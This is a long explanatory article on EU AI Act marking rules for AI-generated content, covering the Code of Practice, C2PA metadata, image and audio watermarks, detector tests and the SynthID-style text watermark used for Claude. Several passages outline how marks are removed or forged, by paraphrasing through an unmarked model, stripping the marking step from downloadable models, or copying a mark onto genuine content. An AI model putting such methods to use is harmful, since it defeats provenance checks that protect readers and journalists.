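AI companies often keep a product's name and replace the model inside it. Suppose the provider of the 2024 chatbot did this on 15 September 2026, leaving the website, subscriptions and brand unchanged. Would the provider still have until 2 December?

Under the clause for high-risk systems, an old system loses its protection once its design changes significantly, and recital 39 adds that the provider must then comply in full. Neither Article 111(4) nor recital 38 contains such a condition.

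One reading is that the provider kept its extra time. Article 50 regulates systems, and a model is only one component of a system. The provider placed this chatbot on the market in 2024 and kept offering it. The lawmakers included a rule about changed designs in the same article of the Omnibus but left it out of the paragraph on marking. A four-month extension that ended with the next update would also have been of little use to providers, who update generative systems constantly.

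The opposite reading relies on the purpose given in Recital 38, which is to give providers time to adapt without disruption. A company that is already replacing its model can easily add marking at the same time, and new technology under an old name may not count as an old system. If it did, a provider could have released an entirely new generator in September as "version 5" of a 2023 system and delayed compliance by eleven weeks, while a newcomer with the same technology had to mark from the start.

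For a simple replacement, the first reading is stronger because it follows the wording and the contrast with Article 111(2) is hard to explain otherwise. This reading becomes weaker the more the product changes. If the September update turned a chatbot that only wrote text into one that also made videos, the provider would have to argue that a video generator nobody could use before September had been on the market since 2024. A court could well reject that argument. It might treat the video function as a new system and let the text function keep its extra time, although Article 111(4) does not provide for such a split.

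A separate app under its own name would be a new system under either reading, even if it ran on the same account and servers.

The old chatbot, its new model and the video function have all had to comply since 2 December 2026, so the dispute could matter only if an authority looked into unmarked content from between August and December. A provider that wanted to be safe could have started marking content when it launched the new model.

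### What the November date would have changed

Under the Parliament's date of 2 November, makers of older systems, such as the chatbot from 2024, would have had 30 fewer days before they had to mark their output. The rule would have covered another month of text, pictures and recordings that providers could otherwise lawfully leave unmarked, which is a lot of content given how much the large services produce. The Parliament had already gained about twice as much time by moving the Council from February to December, which brought the rule forward by 62 days.

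A November deadline would have made no difference to the image generator launched in September or to the start-up's greeting cards. The doubtful cases would still have been doubtful, but for less time. The chatbot with the new model, for example, would have had seven weeks of uncertainty instead of eleven.

A company that waited for the final Code before choosing its marking methods would have had to design, test and release them in under five months, so the extra month could have mattered a good deal. A company that had been marking its output since 2024 had little use for it. A provider that read the March headlines and planned for 2 November would have been a month early with an old system, but could have been up to three months late with a new one.

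## How images, audio and video are marked and checked

The final Code of Practice normally requires each image, audio or video file to carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and the provider must offer a detector that reads both. The Code asks for two marks because they fail in different ways. Metadata can hold a lot of information but often disappears when someone posts the file online. A watermark is more likely to survive posting, but it holds less information and a heavy crop can destroy it.

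### How the Code took shape

The AI Office appointed six independent experts to write the Code, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group that wrote the rules on marking, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. The other three, led by Anja Bechmann, wrote the section on labelling. The six started in November 2025 and drew on 187 written submissions to a public consultation.

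The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) came out in December 2025. The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) followed in March 2026, and the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) on 10 June. Most of the requirements became lighter between the first draft and the final text.

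| Measure for providers | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Required | Required | Required |
| Invisible watermark | Required | Required | Required |
| Second watermark that anyone can read | Not included | Required for images, audio and video | One option among several |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where the marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
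| Record of earlier edits | Required where possible | Optional | Optional |
| Marks built into downloadable models | Required | Encouraged for models in general | Encouraged for models in general |
| Detection that needs no mark | Required of model makers | Optional | Optional |
| Button for adding a visible label | Required, switched on by default | Optional | Optional |

In March the chairs and vice-chairs explained that they had turned measures going beyond the AI Act into voluntary ones, including the record of earlier edits. Under the December draft, the provider of an AI photo editor would have had to check the marks on every incoming picture and record each later step, whether by a person or a machine. The final Code requires only a statement that AI generated or manipulated the content. That matches the law, but a newspaper may learn that AI altered a photograph and still not know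 whether it added a flood or removed a lamp post.

Dropping the rule for downloadable models mattered less. The rule would have required developers to build a watermark into the model itself during training. But the security of such a mark is "inherently limited", according to the first draft's glossary, because anyone who downloads the model also receives, at least implicitly, the key to the watermark, so the rule would mainly have caught people who had no interest in hiding anything.

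The final text is stricter in at least one respect. The list of everyday changes that marks should survive now includes printing and scanning a picture, filming a screen, and recording sound from a loudspeaker.

### What signing brings

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs a section must accept all of its commitments. The signatures were conditional on a positive assessment of the Code. The European Commission (2026) reports that both it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the Code adequate. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the provider section.

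Signatories can now use the Code to show any authority checking them in the EU that they comply with the marking rule. As with any code of practice, doing so does not give them immunity.

A company can legally decline to sign the Code, but it then has to explain and document its own methods. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and may have to compare their measures with those in the Code, so the Code is likely to be the standard for them too.

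### What the Code requires of providers

The Code uses "will" for measures that a signatory must take, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones.

The first form of marking is signed metadata, which is required wherever the file format can hold it. The provider records whether AI generated or manipulated the content, adds a time stamp and signs the record digitally. The provider may also record its own name, the name of the system and the kind of edit the system made. The Code does not name a standard, but the IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, concluded that only the open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) fits the Code's description.

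Extra metadata can expose people's personal information. In its comments on the March draft, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) argued for limiting such data to what is strictly necessary or what the user has chosen to include. The final Code largely follows this and encourages providers to keep any personal information separate from the AI mark. WITNESS also wanted the Code to explicitly allow companies to delete personal details from existing records when the person concerned asks. The final text has only a general exception for legitimate processing, which is less clear.

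The second required mark is an imperceptible watermark, which the provider can add while the system generates the content or afterwards. For now, providers must use both marks on images, audio and video, except in closed products such as a car's navigation system. They can later switch to a single technique if they prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well as the two combined.

Fingerprinting and logging are optional. A fingerprint is a condensed description calculated from the content of a picture or recording. The provider stores it in a database and later compares it with files that people want to check. Logging means storing the output itself, and suits text better. These methods can recognise a file that has lost both its marks, because the evidence is in the provider's database. But the database keeps growing, and it holds information about what people have made. Bontcheva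 and colleagues therefore require any provider that logs output to let users control what it stores and for how long. They do not accept fingerprinting or logging as a substitute for marks.

Providers must also make their best efforts to preserve existing metadata where technically feasible, such as when someone uploads a marked picture to another company's AI editor. Their terms of use must forbid users from deliberately removing metadata marks, although makers of open-source systems need only alert users to this as good practice. Signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools made to get around marks.

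The duty to preserve existing marks covers only metadata, whereas the December draft covered every detectable mark. This leaves a small gap, because an AI tool that brightens a picture may accidentally damage another company's watermark. The tool's provider does not have to add a new one, since brightening is standard editing.

Providers can offer the required detector as a public specification, a downloadable program or an online service. It must be free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users when checking is expensive. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups and authorities can always run unlimited checks for free.

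The detector must show whether it found metadata or a watermark, and the provider must delete uploaded files straight after the check. A newspaper can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, which would help if somebody later disputed its decision not to publish. A replacement detector must recognise the old marks. If the provider closes down and nothing replaces the detector, the provider must hand it to the authorities.

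Providers must test their marks and detectors before launch and regularly afterwards. There are no recognised benchmarks yet, so companies use internal ones. If one provider reports excellent results after light compression and another reports mediocre results after severe cropping, the figures don't show whose watermark is better.

### One picture from generator to newsroom

In the earlier example, a newspaper's picture desk receives an AI-generated picture of a flooded town. Here we assume that the generator's provider has signed the Code.

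The provider adds the watermark before signing the record, because the record is tied to the exact contents of the file and any later change to the pixels would invalidate it. Google's SynthID is one such watermark. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an encoder that changes the finished picture in ways people do not notice, and a matching decoder that later looks for those changes. Because the encoder works on the finished picture, Google can use it with any image generator, but it also has to be fast and must not spoil the picture.

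Next, the provider's software writes the C2PA record, called a manifest. Its "digitalSourceType" field records whether the content came from a camera or microphone, from AI, or from a mixture. The software calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if the data change, and signs the manifest with the provider's private key. Anyone can use the provider's public certificate to check who signed the manifest and whether anybody has altered it.

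If the picture's creator opens it in an editor that supports C2PA, such as Photoshop, the editor can add a second manifest. AI Frontiers explains that the new manifest includes a hash of the first, so a quick calculation will show whether someone has tampered with the first manifest.

So far both marks are intact, as they would be in an exact copy of the file. When the creator posts the picture on a social network, the network makes a smaller, more compressed version, which often removes the metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format among the ways metadata can be lost or broken. Even if the network copies the old manifest into the new file, the hash in it no longer matches the picture. The Code, like the Commission's guidelines, only encourages platforms to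 preserve metadata.

The watermark is copied into the new version along with the pixels. Compression changes the pixels slightly, but a good watermark tolerates that. A reader then takes a screenshot and sends it to the newspaper. The screenshot is a new file without the original metadata, but it may well still contain the watermark.

The picture desk uploads the screenshot to the provider's detector, which looks for both marks. OpenAI's checking service, for example, gives separate results for C2PA and SynthID. A valid C2PA record can show who issued it, which model made the picture and when, but the screenshot retains only the watermark. The desk learns that the provider's system made or altered the picture, which is what it most needed to know, but probably not when or how.

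The desk would have found nothing if the file had been marked only with metadata. A watermark alone would have required the right company's detector, even for an untouched file, because watermarks have no common standard, whereas metadata has C2PA.

Combining metadata with a watermark helps less when the same edits destroy both. Suppose, for illustration, that posting removes the metadata from 60 percent of pictures and ruins the watermark in 10 percent. If the two losses were independent, 6 percent of pictures would lose both marks. But severe editing tends to damage both at once, so the real share would be between 6 and 10 percent.

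### Sound and video

Audio files can also carry signed metadata, along with a watermark in the sound itself. This watermark has to survive different changes from one in an image. The Code's examples include stretching a recording, shifting its pitch, enhancing a voice, and playing the recording aloud while another device records it. Re-recording, like taking a screenshot, creates a new file with none of the original's metadata. OpenAI started adding SynthID to supported audio on 31 July 2026, ten weeks after announcing the same for images.

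A video can combine genuine footage with a cloned voice, or artificial pictures with a real recording, so a single verdict for the whole file could mislead. Google's Gemini app checks the pictures and sound separately and can report, for example, that it found a watermark only in the audio between the tenth and twentieth seconds. The final text of the Code omits the March draft's requirement that providers coordinate the marks across a file, as far as feasible, so that a detector could still recognise them after someone had swapped the soundtrack.

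Live video is even harder to watermark, because the provider has to insert the watermark as the video goes out. The March draft required such a watermark only to be as reliable as the best real-time methods. The final Code makes the same allowance more generally, accepting that limits on computing time may affect quality.

Detectors for video also lag behind those for images. When the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, compared the main detectors, OpenAI's public tool handled only images and audio (EBU, 2026). Journalists were getting around this by uploading screenshots from videos, which can reveal AI-generated pictures but not an AI-generated voice, because screenshots have no sound.

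### How well marks survive ordinary handling

The clearest public measurement comes from Reuters, which tested Meta's detector in July 2026. Reuters made 40 pictures with Muse Image, Meta's new generator, and uploaded the originals, then versions cropped to between about a third and a half of their original size. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 of the cropped versions (55 percent), according to GDN Online.

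The test used only 40 pictures, so the true failure rate for crops of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 70 percent. Even 40 percent is high for an edit people make every day. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* pointed out that Meta had said on its website that the detector could identify its pictures after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that a heavy crop could destroy the signal.

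These crops removed at least half of each picture, and a light trim might have done no harm. The result also covers only one company's new watermark and should not be applied to SynthID or any other. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo, who had not evaluated Meta's tool, told Reuters that cropping, resizing, heavy compression and editing can all weaken a watermark, depending on its design. The University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026) reproduces the comment.

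The Code lists cropping among the typical operations that marks should survive, but it sets no minimum detection rate and does not specify how much of a picture may be missing. Meta would find it hard to defend a watermark with a 55 percent failure rate as robust, but it could argue that nobody has yet shown one that does much better on such small fragments. To settle this, an authority would have to compare several companies' watermarks on the same crops.

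Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran 243 tests on tools from a wider group of companies. It found no dedicated public detector for seven of the providers. Of the detectors it did find, only one recognised every image made by the same company's generator. A missing detector was not necessarily a breach of the AI Act, because of the extra time for older systems. The missed images are more worrying, because a company's own images should be the easiest for its detector to recognise.

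The EBU tested SynthID on a harder case, a photograph of a screen showing a picture made by Google's AI, and the detector missed it. One test can't establish a failure rate, but the Code's list also includes filming or photographing a screen.

There is much less evidence about false alarms. All 40 of Reuters' pictures came from AI, so its test could not measure how often the detector flags a genuine photograph. The rate has to be extremely low because people use these tools so much. Google said in May 2026 that users had run 50 million checks in the Gemini app, according to PPC Land. If half of those checks had involved genuine material, a false alarm rate of just one in 10,000 would have wrongly flagged 2,500 genuine items. The Code requires providers to measure their error rates on content from other sources as well as their own, but does not require them to publish the results.

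All these figures concern ordinary handling, but people who set out to remove a mark often can. Metadata is easy to remove, and the EBU found that internet users had already built tools that claim to remove SynthID. Under the Code, providers should assess such deliberate attacks but need not defeat every one. The Code's ban on offering removal tools applies only to the companies that signed it.

### Who can check, and whose marks they can read

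Google first offered its SynthID Detector to journalists and other testers in 2025 and has since opened it to everyone, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The other large companies launched public detectors during 2026. Most of these recognise only their own company's output.

| Detector | Whose content it recognises | Files | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google and partners, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, audio, video | Everyone |
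| SynthID check in the Gemini app | Google | Images, audio, video | Gemini users |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI | Images, audio | Everyone |
| Meta's detector | Meta | Images, audio, video | Everyone, as a preview |
| TikTok's detector | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Images, video | Everyone, as a preview |
| Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector | Many generators, with or without marks | Video | Media companies and other businesses; the public can try a demo |

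A company's detector may not recognise another company's content, even when both use the same watermark. OpenAI and Google both use SynthID, but Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that Gemini can only recognise content created by Google. Someone checking an OpenAI picture has to use OpenAI's tool or the separate SynthID Detector. Neither detects Meta's watermark, Content Seal, which is a different technology.

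Nvidia's detector searches a video for statistical traces that AI generation tends to leave, rather than for added marks, a method known as forensic detection. Google sells a similar service for images, which examines noise patterns and other small irregularities in the pixels, according to InfoQ (2026). Forensic tools can in principle catch content from generators that never add marks. However, they estimate a probability rather than find a deliberate signal, and the EBU had mixed results with Nvidia's demo. Bontcheva and colleagues judged the method too immature to satisfy Article 50(2), so providers may offer it only as a supplement and may limit it to experts.

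Any compatible program can read a C2PA record from any provider, and Google has added C2PA checks to Gemini. But if the record is missing, a fact-checker has to upload the picture to one company's detector after another.

The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to improve this. They can connect their detectors to a common system that passes each query to the right company, or build a shared detector that other signatories may join. They can also add a "signpost", a second mark that anyone can read and that names the detector to use, or choose any other solution that works comparably well.

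For the picture desk, a signpost, the second watermark that the March draft made compulsory, would be the quickest option because one scan would show where to send the flood picture. But a mark that anyone can read is also easier to remove or imitate, and according to the March draft, the signpost offered no guarantee of security. A common query system avoids that problem but may send an unpublished picture to several companies. Under the Code, providers choose which solution to use, so the desk may still need more than one tool after February if different groups of companies choose different ones.

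### What a result proves

If a detector finds no mark, that is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. The picture might come from another company's generator, or from a model that someone runs at home without any marking. It might have been made before the company began watermarking, or it might have lost its marks. OpenAI's tool therefore reports no definite result when it finds no mark.

The Reuters result gives an idea of how weak the evidence from a missing mark can be. The picture desk might receive 1,000 heavily cropped pictures, half of them genuine photographs and half from Meta's generator. A detector that misses 55 percent of the Meta pictures and never raises a false alarm would find no mark on 775 of the 1,000, and 275 of those would be artificial. Finding no mark would therefore lower the chance that a picture came from Meta's generator only from 50 percent to about 35 percent.

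Finding a mark is far more informative, especially if the C2PA signature is valid. But it shows only that AI was used in making the file, perhaps for a small change. If a photographer uses an AI tool to replace the background behind a real flood victim, the picture may carry the same watermark as an invented scene. Someone might also try to discredit a genuine photograph by copying an AI mark onto it, one of the attacks that providers should test for under the Code. The picture desk would still have to find the photographer, or someone who was in the town that day.

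## How text is marked

A picture can carry both signed metadata and a watermark, but a chatbot's answer can usually carry only the watermark. Google and Anthropic watermark text through the choice of words. A language model chooses at random between words that fit, and the watermark replaces the random numbers used for that choice with numbers calculated from a secret key. A detector with the key can later find the pattern if the passage is long enough and nobody has rewritten it.

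### Why metadata does not fit

A provider can store a signed record of origin alongside the text in a PDF, Word document or web page. Correcting even a comma would invalidate the record, according to the European Commission's study of text marking. If a reader copies a paragraph into an email, the record is lost because only the characters are copied. Text in a chat window has no document in which to store a record.

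A provider could hide the record among the characters instead. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters with no width, and the C2PA standard describes a way to embed its records in plain text. The study describes such methods as immature, and a few lines of code or a scan of a printed page would remove the hidden characters. A provider could also use lookalike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", but the blogger Sean Goedecke points out that anyone can swap them back. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states that the company adds no hidden characters to Claude's text.

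### How a language model picks each word

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Grey" and "overcast" are both likely next words, while "sugary" is very unlikely. Suppose each word is a single token and the model gives "grey" a probability of 72 percent and "overcast" 28 percent (these figures are invented). If the model completed the sentence a thousand times, it would write "grey" about 720 times and "overcast" about 280 times.

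The more predictable the next token is, the less a watermark can influence which one is chosen. After "2 + 2 =", for example, nearly all the probability usually falls on "4". Developers can also make the choice more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the software favour the most likely tokens more strongly.

In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, sketched a scheme that hides a mark in these random draws. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research group blog BLOPIG, traces Claude's watermark to this scheme.

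A well-known method from 2023 changes the model's word probabilities. At each position, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green words more likely. In an example from the European Commission's study, 72 of the 100 tokens in a marked passage were green, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The drawback is that the model may choose a word it had originally scored as less suitable.

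### How SynthID-Text works

Google DeepMind's watermarking method, SynthID-Text, can leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

The provider first chooses a secret key, which is a long random number. Before each new token, the software feeds the key and the last few tokens (four in the published experiments) into a scrambling function, which produces another number called the seed. The same inputs always produce the same seed, but nobody can predict it without the key. The software uses the seed to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1, as if tossing a coin for each. "Overcast" might score 1 in one sentence and 0 in the next, so the watermark does not make Claude favor a fixed list of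 words.

The software then runs a tournament. In a version with three rounds, it draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities. The same word can be drawn more than once, so the eight might be "grey" six times and "overcast" twice. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the higher-scoring one in each pair advances, with ties settled by a random draw. The four winners are paired in a second round under a new set of scores, and the last two compete in a third. The winner of that round becomes the next word.

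Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running these directly would require drawing more than a billion candidates for each token, so they also describe a more efficient way to calculate the result. On the model they timed, 30 rounds slowed text generation by only 0.57 percent.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the language model. At each position, it recreates the seed from the preceding tokens and calculates the scores of the token that appears there. It then averages the scores across the passage. Human authors choose words without knowing the scores, so human text should average close to 0.5. Marked text should average higher, because tokens with high scores were more likely to be chosen.

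### A worked example with one round

The following example is much simpler than the real system. It has one round with two candidate words, and each word scores 0 or 1 with equal chance.

Let *c* be the probability that both candidates are the same word. For "grey" at 72 percent and "overcast" at 28 percent, *c* is 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.6. If the candidates coincide, that word wins whatever its score, so the winner's mean score is 0.5. If they differ, the winner scores 0 only when both candidates score 0. This happens a quarter of the time, so the mean is 0.75. Combining the two cases gives:

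mean score of the winner = 0.5*c* + 0.75(1 − *c*) = 0.75 − 0.25*c*

With *c* = 0.6, the mean is 0.60, against 0.5 in unmarked text.

That difference is useless for judging one word, since an unmarked word scores 1 half the time. Over 200 tokens, however, the average for unmarked text is rarely far from 0.5. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 0.5/√200, or about 0.035. An average of 0.60 is about 2.8 standard deviations above 0.5, written *z* = 2.8. Roughly 1 in 430 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

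The next table shows how much text the example needs to reach the same certainty when the model has more or less choice.

| Typical split between two words | *c* | Winner's mean score | Tokens needed for *z* = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.625 | About 130 |
| 72% and 28% | 0.6 | 0.60 | 200 |
| 89% and 11% | 0.8 | 0.55 | About 800 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.9 | 0.525 | About 3,200 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.0 | 0.50 | No length is enough |

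When *c* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the excess over 0.5 falls from 0.10 to 0.025, a quarter of what it was. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the length, so the detector needs 16 times (4²) as much text.

Computer code is often this predictable, because a program may stop working if one symbol changes. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, although the comments programmers write for each other allow more freedom. Passages full of names and dates are hard to mark for the same reason.

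The real system gets more evidence from each token than this example does because it averages 30 sets of scores. Each additional round adds less evidence than the one before, since the earlier rounds have already used up some of the randomness. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to choose the next word with less randomness, so the watermark may become harder to detect as models improve.

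### Why the choice stays unbiased on average

For any given seed, the tournament favours some words. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its chance rises from 72 percent to about 92 percent. If the scores are reversed, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", and its chance falls to about 52 percent. If the scores are equal, its chance stays at 72 percent.

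Over all possible keys, the four combinations of scores are equally likely. The average of 92%, 52%, 72% and 72% is 72%, which is the model's original probability for "grey". The same holds for any probability *p*. "Grey" fills both places with probability *p*² and then always wins. The pair is mixed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and "grey" wins half of those pairs on average. Its total probability of winning is therefore *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*.

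This works only with two candidates in each match. With three, the chance of "grey" would drop from 72 percent to about 70 percent, because a rarer word could beat two copies of a common one with a single high score. Dathathri and colleagues call such versions "distortionary". They make the mark easier to detect but somewhat reduce the text's quality.

The average is over keys, so a provider that uses the same key for many answers does not get the full benefit. Whenever the same four tokens come up, the watermark favours the same words, so people who ask the same question may receive more similar answers than they would without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this loss of variety. Within a single answer, their software leaves out the watermark whenever a group of four tokens recurs, because repeating the same bias can make a model loop.

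### The live test on Gemini

Google tested the method on its Gemini chatbot before the 2024 paper came out. It sent a random fraction of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it, then compared how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 percent lower. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

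In a second test, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. They had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Google then introduced the watermark in Gemini, which Dathathri and colleagues believed was the first large-scale use of this kind of text watermark. Google DeepMind released a version that other developers can add to their own models through a software library described in Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*.

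The Gemini test is strong evidence that ordinary users didn't find the watermarked answers worse, but weaker evidence that watermarking doesn't harm careful prose. Most people who click thumbs-down probably do so because an answer is wrong or unhelpful, not because of the choice between two near-synonyms.

### The dispute over quality in August 2026

Anthropic announced on 11 August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text, and explained the method three days later. According to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, many users cancelled their subscriptions and complained on social media.

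The technology writer John Gruber makes the fullest case against the watermark's effect on prose in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close, but a good writer would have a reason to prefer one. Gruber wants a model to choose the best word every time, and accepts compromises on quality only for speed and cost, because those benefit the user and a hidden mark doesn't.

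Gruber also felt misled. Anthropic had first promised an imperceptible mark that would not change the meaning, quality or readability of the text. He took this literally and guessed that the company would use invisible characters, since he couldn't see how else it could keep the promise.

Anthropic replies that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. It compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is just as good, but someone who knows pi could later work out where the moves came from. The watermark would not make Claude write a word it would otherwise hardly ever use, such as "nubilous", an obscure word for cloudy. Anthropic also reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures.

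Bontcheva and Pedreschi, who led the work on the Code's marking rules, also rejected the criticism. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news site Euractiv in which Bontcheva said that quality suffers only in very short texts. Pedreschi agreed, and a Commission spokesperson denied that the rules make AI writing worse.

Gruber is right about synonyms, but his argument mostly applies to random sampling, which models used long before watermarks. In the weather example, the model writes "overcast" 28 percent of the time without a watermark, and equally often on average with one, even though "grey" is more likely. Always choosing the most likely word would remove the randomness that the watermark depends on, but that word isn't always the best one.

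Anthropic's comparison with pi leaves out the loss of variety. If every game of Monopoly started from the same digit, the players would make the same moves. The watermark reduces variety less than that because the seed changes with the preceding words. A company that asks Claude for 500 slightly different product descriptions could still notice the effect, but a test that rates one answer at a time would not detect it.

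Gruber's complaint that the mark serves somebody other than the user would stand even if watermarking had no effect on the quality of the text. It is an objection to the purpose of Article 50(2), and the people who hold it would have to weigh it against the benefit to readers who want to know where a text came from. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, also thinks users have reason to be upset, but not about the prose. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), he argues that the law is aimed at a threat that never really materialised and that most of the burden will fall on people who use the tools properly.

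Masnick adds that Anthropic appears to go further than the law requires. The company marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. This puzzled the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, since the software adds the mark during writing and could in principle switch it off for users outside the EU. A reader replied that Anthropic cannot know where a text will end up. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported in October that OpenAI would add an invisible watermark only in the EU, to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

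### The 200-token threshold

Bontcheva said the drafters and the major providers had discussed the Code's exemption for texts under 200 tokens, and she linked the exemption to quality.

The one-round example suggests why a watermark would harm a short text more than a long one. At 50 tokens, an average of 0.60 is only 1.4 standard deviations above chance, and about 1 in 13 unmarked texts would score as high. The average would have to rise to 0.70 to give the same certainty as a 200-token passage. The provider could use more rounds, but each extra round would help less. Beyond that, it would have to favour high-scoring words more strongly, for example by letting three or more candidates compete, and this would distort the choice of words.

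The threshold is a compromise rather than a technical limit. Researchers have detected some watermarks in as few as 35 tokens, according to the European Commission's study, although the result depended heavily on how predictable the text was. For code or dry factual prose, 200 tokens may be far too few.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that watermarks apply to all text from supported models but may not give a reliable signal in very short passages. The threshold applies to what the system writes, so a 1,000-token answer needs a mark even if somebody later quotes two sentences from it, which will probably be too short to check.

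### Paraphrase and translation

A watermark in the choice of words survives copying and pasting, unlike metadata, but editing the words weakens it. In the published experiments, each seed depends on the previous four tokens, so replacing one token removes the evidence from that token and the next four. In the one-round example, replacing every tenth token of a 200-token passage would remove half the evidence and lower *z* from 2.8 to 1.4. Replacing every fifth token would remove all the evidence.

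The mark can withstand more editing in a longer text. Anthropic expects light edits to leave some of the mark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. According to the European Commission's study, even paraphrasing often leaves stretches of the original wording intact, and these may be long enough for a detector to find the mark. OpenAI's tests showed that editing can weaken its watermark, according to Southern.

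People can remove the mark by asking a second model that doesn't watermark its output to paraphrase the text. Goedecke calls this trivial and contrasts it with the Code's requirement that the mark be difficult to separate from the content. Raschka points out that the user doesn't know which words carry the evidence, so a thorough rewrite has to change many words and may make the text worse. Attackers can narrow the search with a technique from 2025, described in the United Nations University article, that finds the words where the model had the most choice and rewrites those while preserving the meaning.

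Translation can remove a mark or add one. An English essay by Claude loses its mark when it is run through a translation program that has no watermark, because none of Claude's word choices remain. If someone asks Claude to translate an essay they wrote themselves, the translation carries Claude's mark because Claude chooses every word. The Commission's guidelines do not require a mark in this case.

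The software that picks each token also adds the watermark, so a user who runs a downloadable model at home can delete that step and may not need to edit the text. Developers can instead train the model on marked text until it reproduces the pattern. In one experiment in the European Commission's study, marking only 5 percent of the training data was enough. The resulting signal tends to be weaker and to require longer passages to detect, and further training can remove it.

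Making a mark harder to remove also makes it easier to abuse. Suppose Claude writes a 600-word article saying that a medicine is safe for children, and someone changes "safe" to "unsafe". Changing one word barely affects a detector's score, so the detector will still link the article to Claude. Researchers have also sent a watermarked model many queries and learned enough of the pattern to imitate it in other text.

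### Human drafts and false accusations

When a person writes a text and asks Claude only to improve it, Claude usually returns the whole text but copies most of the words, and copying leaves almost no choice of words. In the one-round example, if Claude chose 50 words in a 1,000-token draft and copied the rest, the average score would be 0.505, far too close to 0.5 to detect. This fits Anthropic's statement that a simple proofread may leave too few changes to register.

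If Claude rewrites half of the same draft, the average rises to 0.55 and *z* to about 3.2. A text written entirely by Claude would have the same average if its subject left the model little choice (*c* = 0.8). A detector that uses only the score cannot distinguish these cases, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Many people use Claude in this way. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a communications team that drafts its own press release and has Claude clean it up or translate it. CEPA, a policy research organisation, points to people who work in English as an additional language, who have more reason than most to ask an AI for help with their wording. It cites a British Council estimate that they outnumber native speakers by about four to one.

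Watermarks are fairer to non-native speakers than ordinary AI detectors in one respect. Dathathri and colleagues note that detectors that judge style may produce more false alarms for these writers. A watermark detector compares the words with secret scores, so anyone who writes without AI should face the same small risk of a false alarm, whatever their style. But a non-native speaker who has Claude rework every paragraph may well produce a marked text, while a fluent colleague with the same ideas doesn't need that help.

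The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog on academic publishing, raises the concern that readers will make snap judgements when they learn that AI was involved. This problem also affects people who only quote AI text. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* reports Anthropic's warning that a quotation from Claude can carry the mark into another document. If a student quotes several paragraphs of Claude's text to criticise them, a detector could correctly flag those paragraphs, but the result would not show who wrote the rest of the essay.

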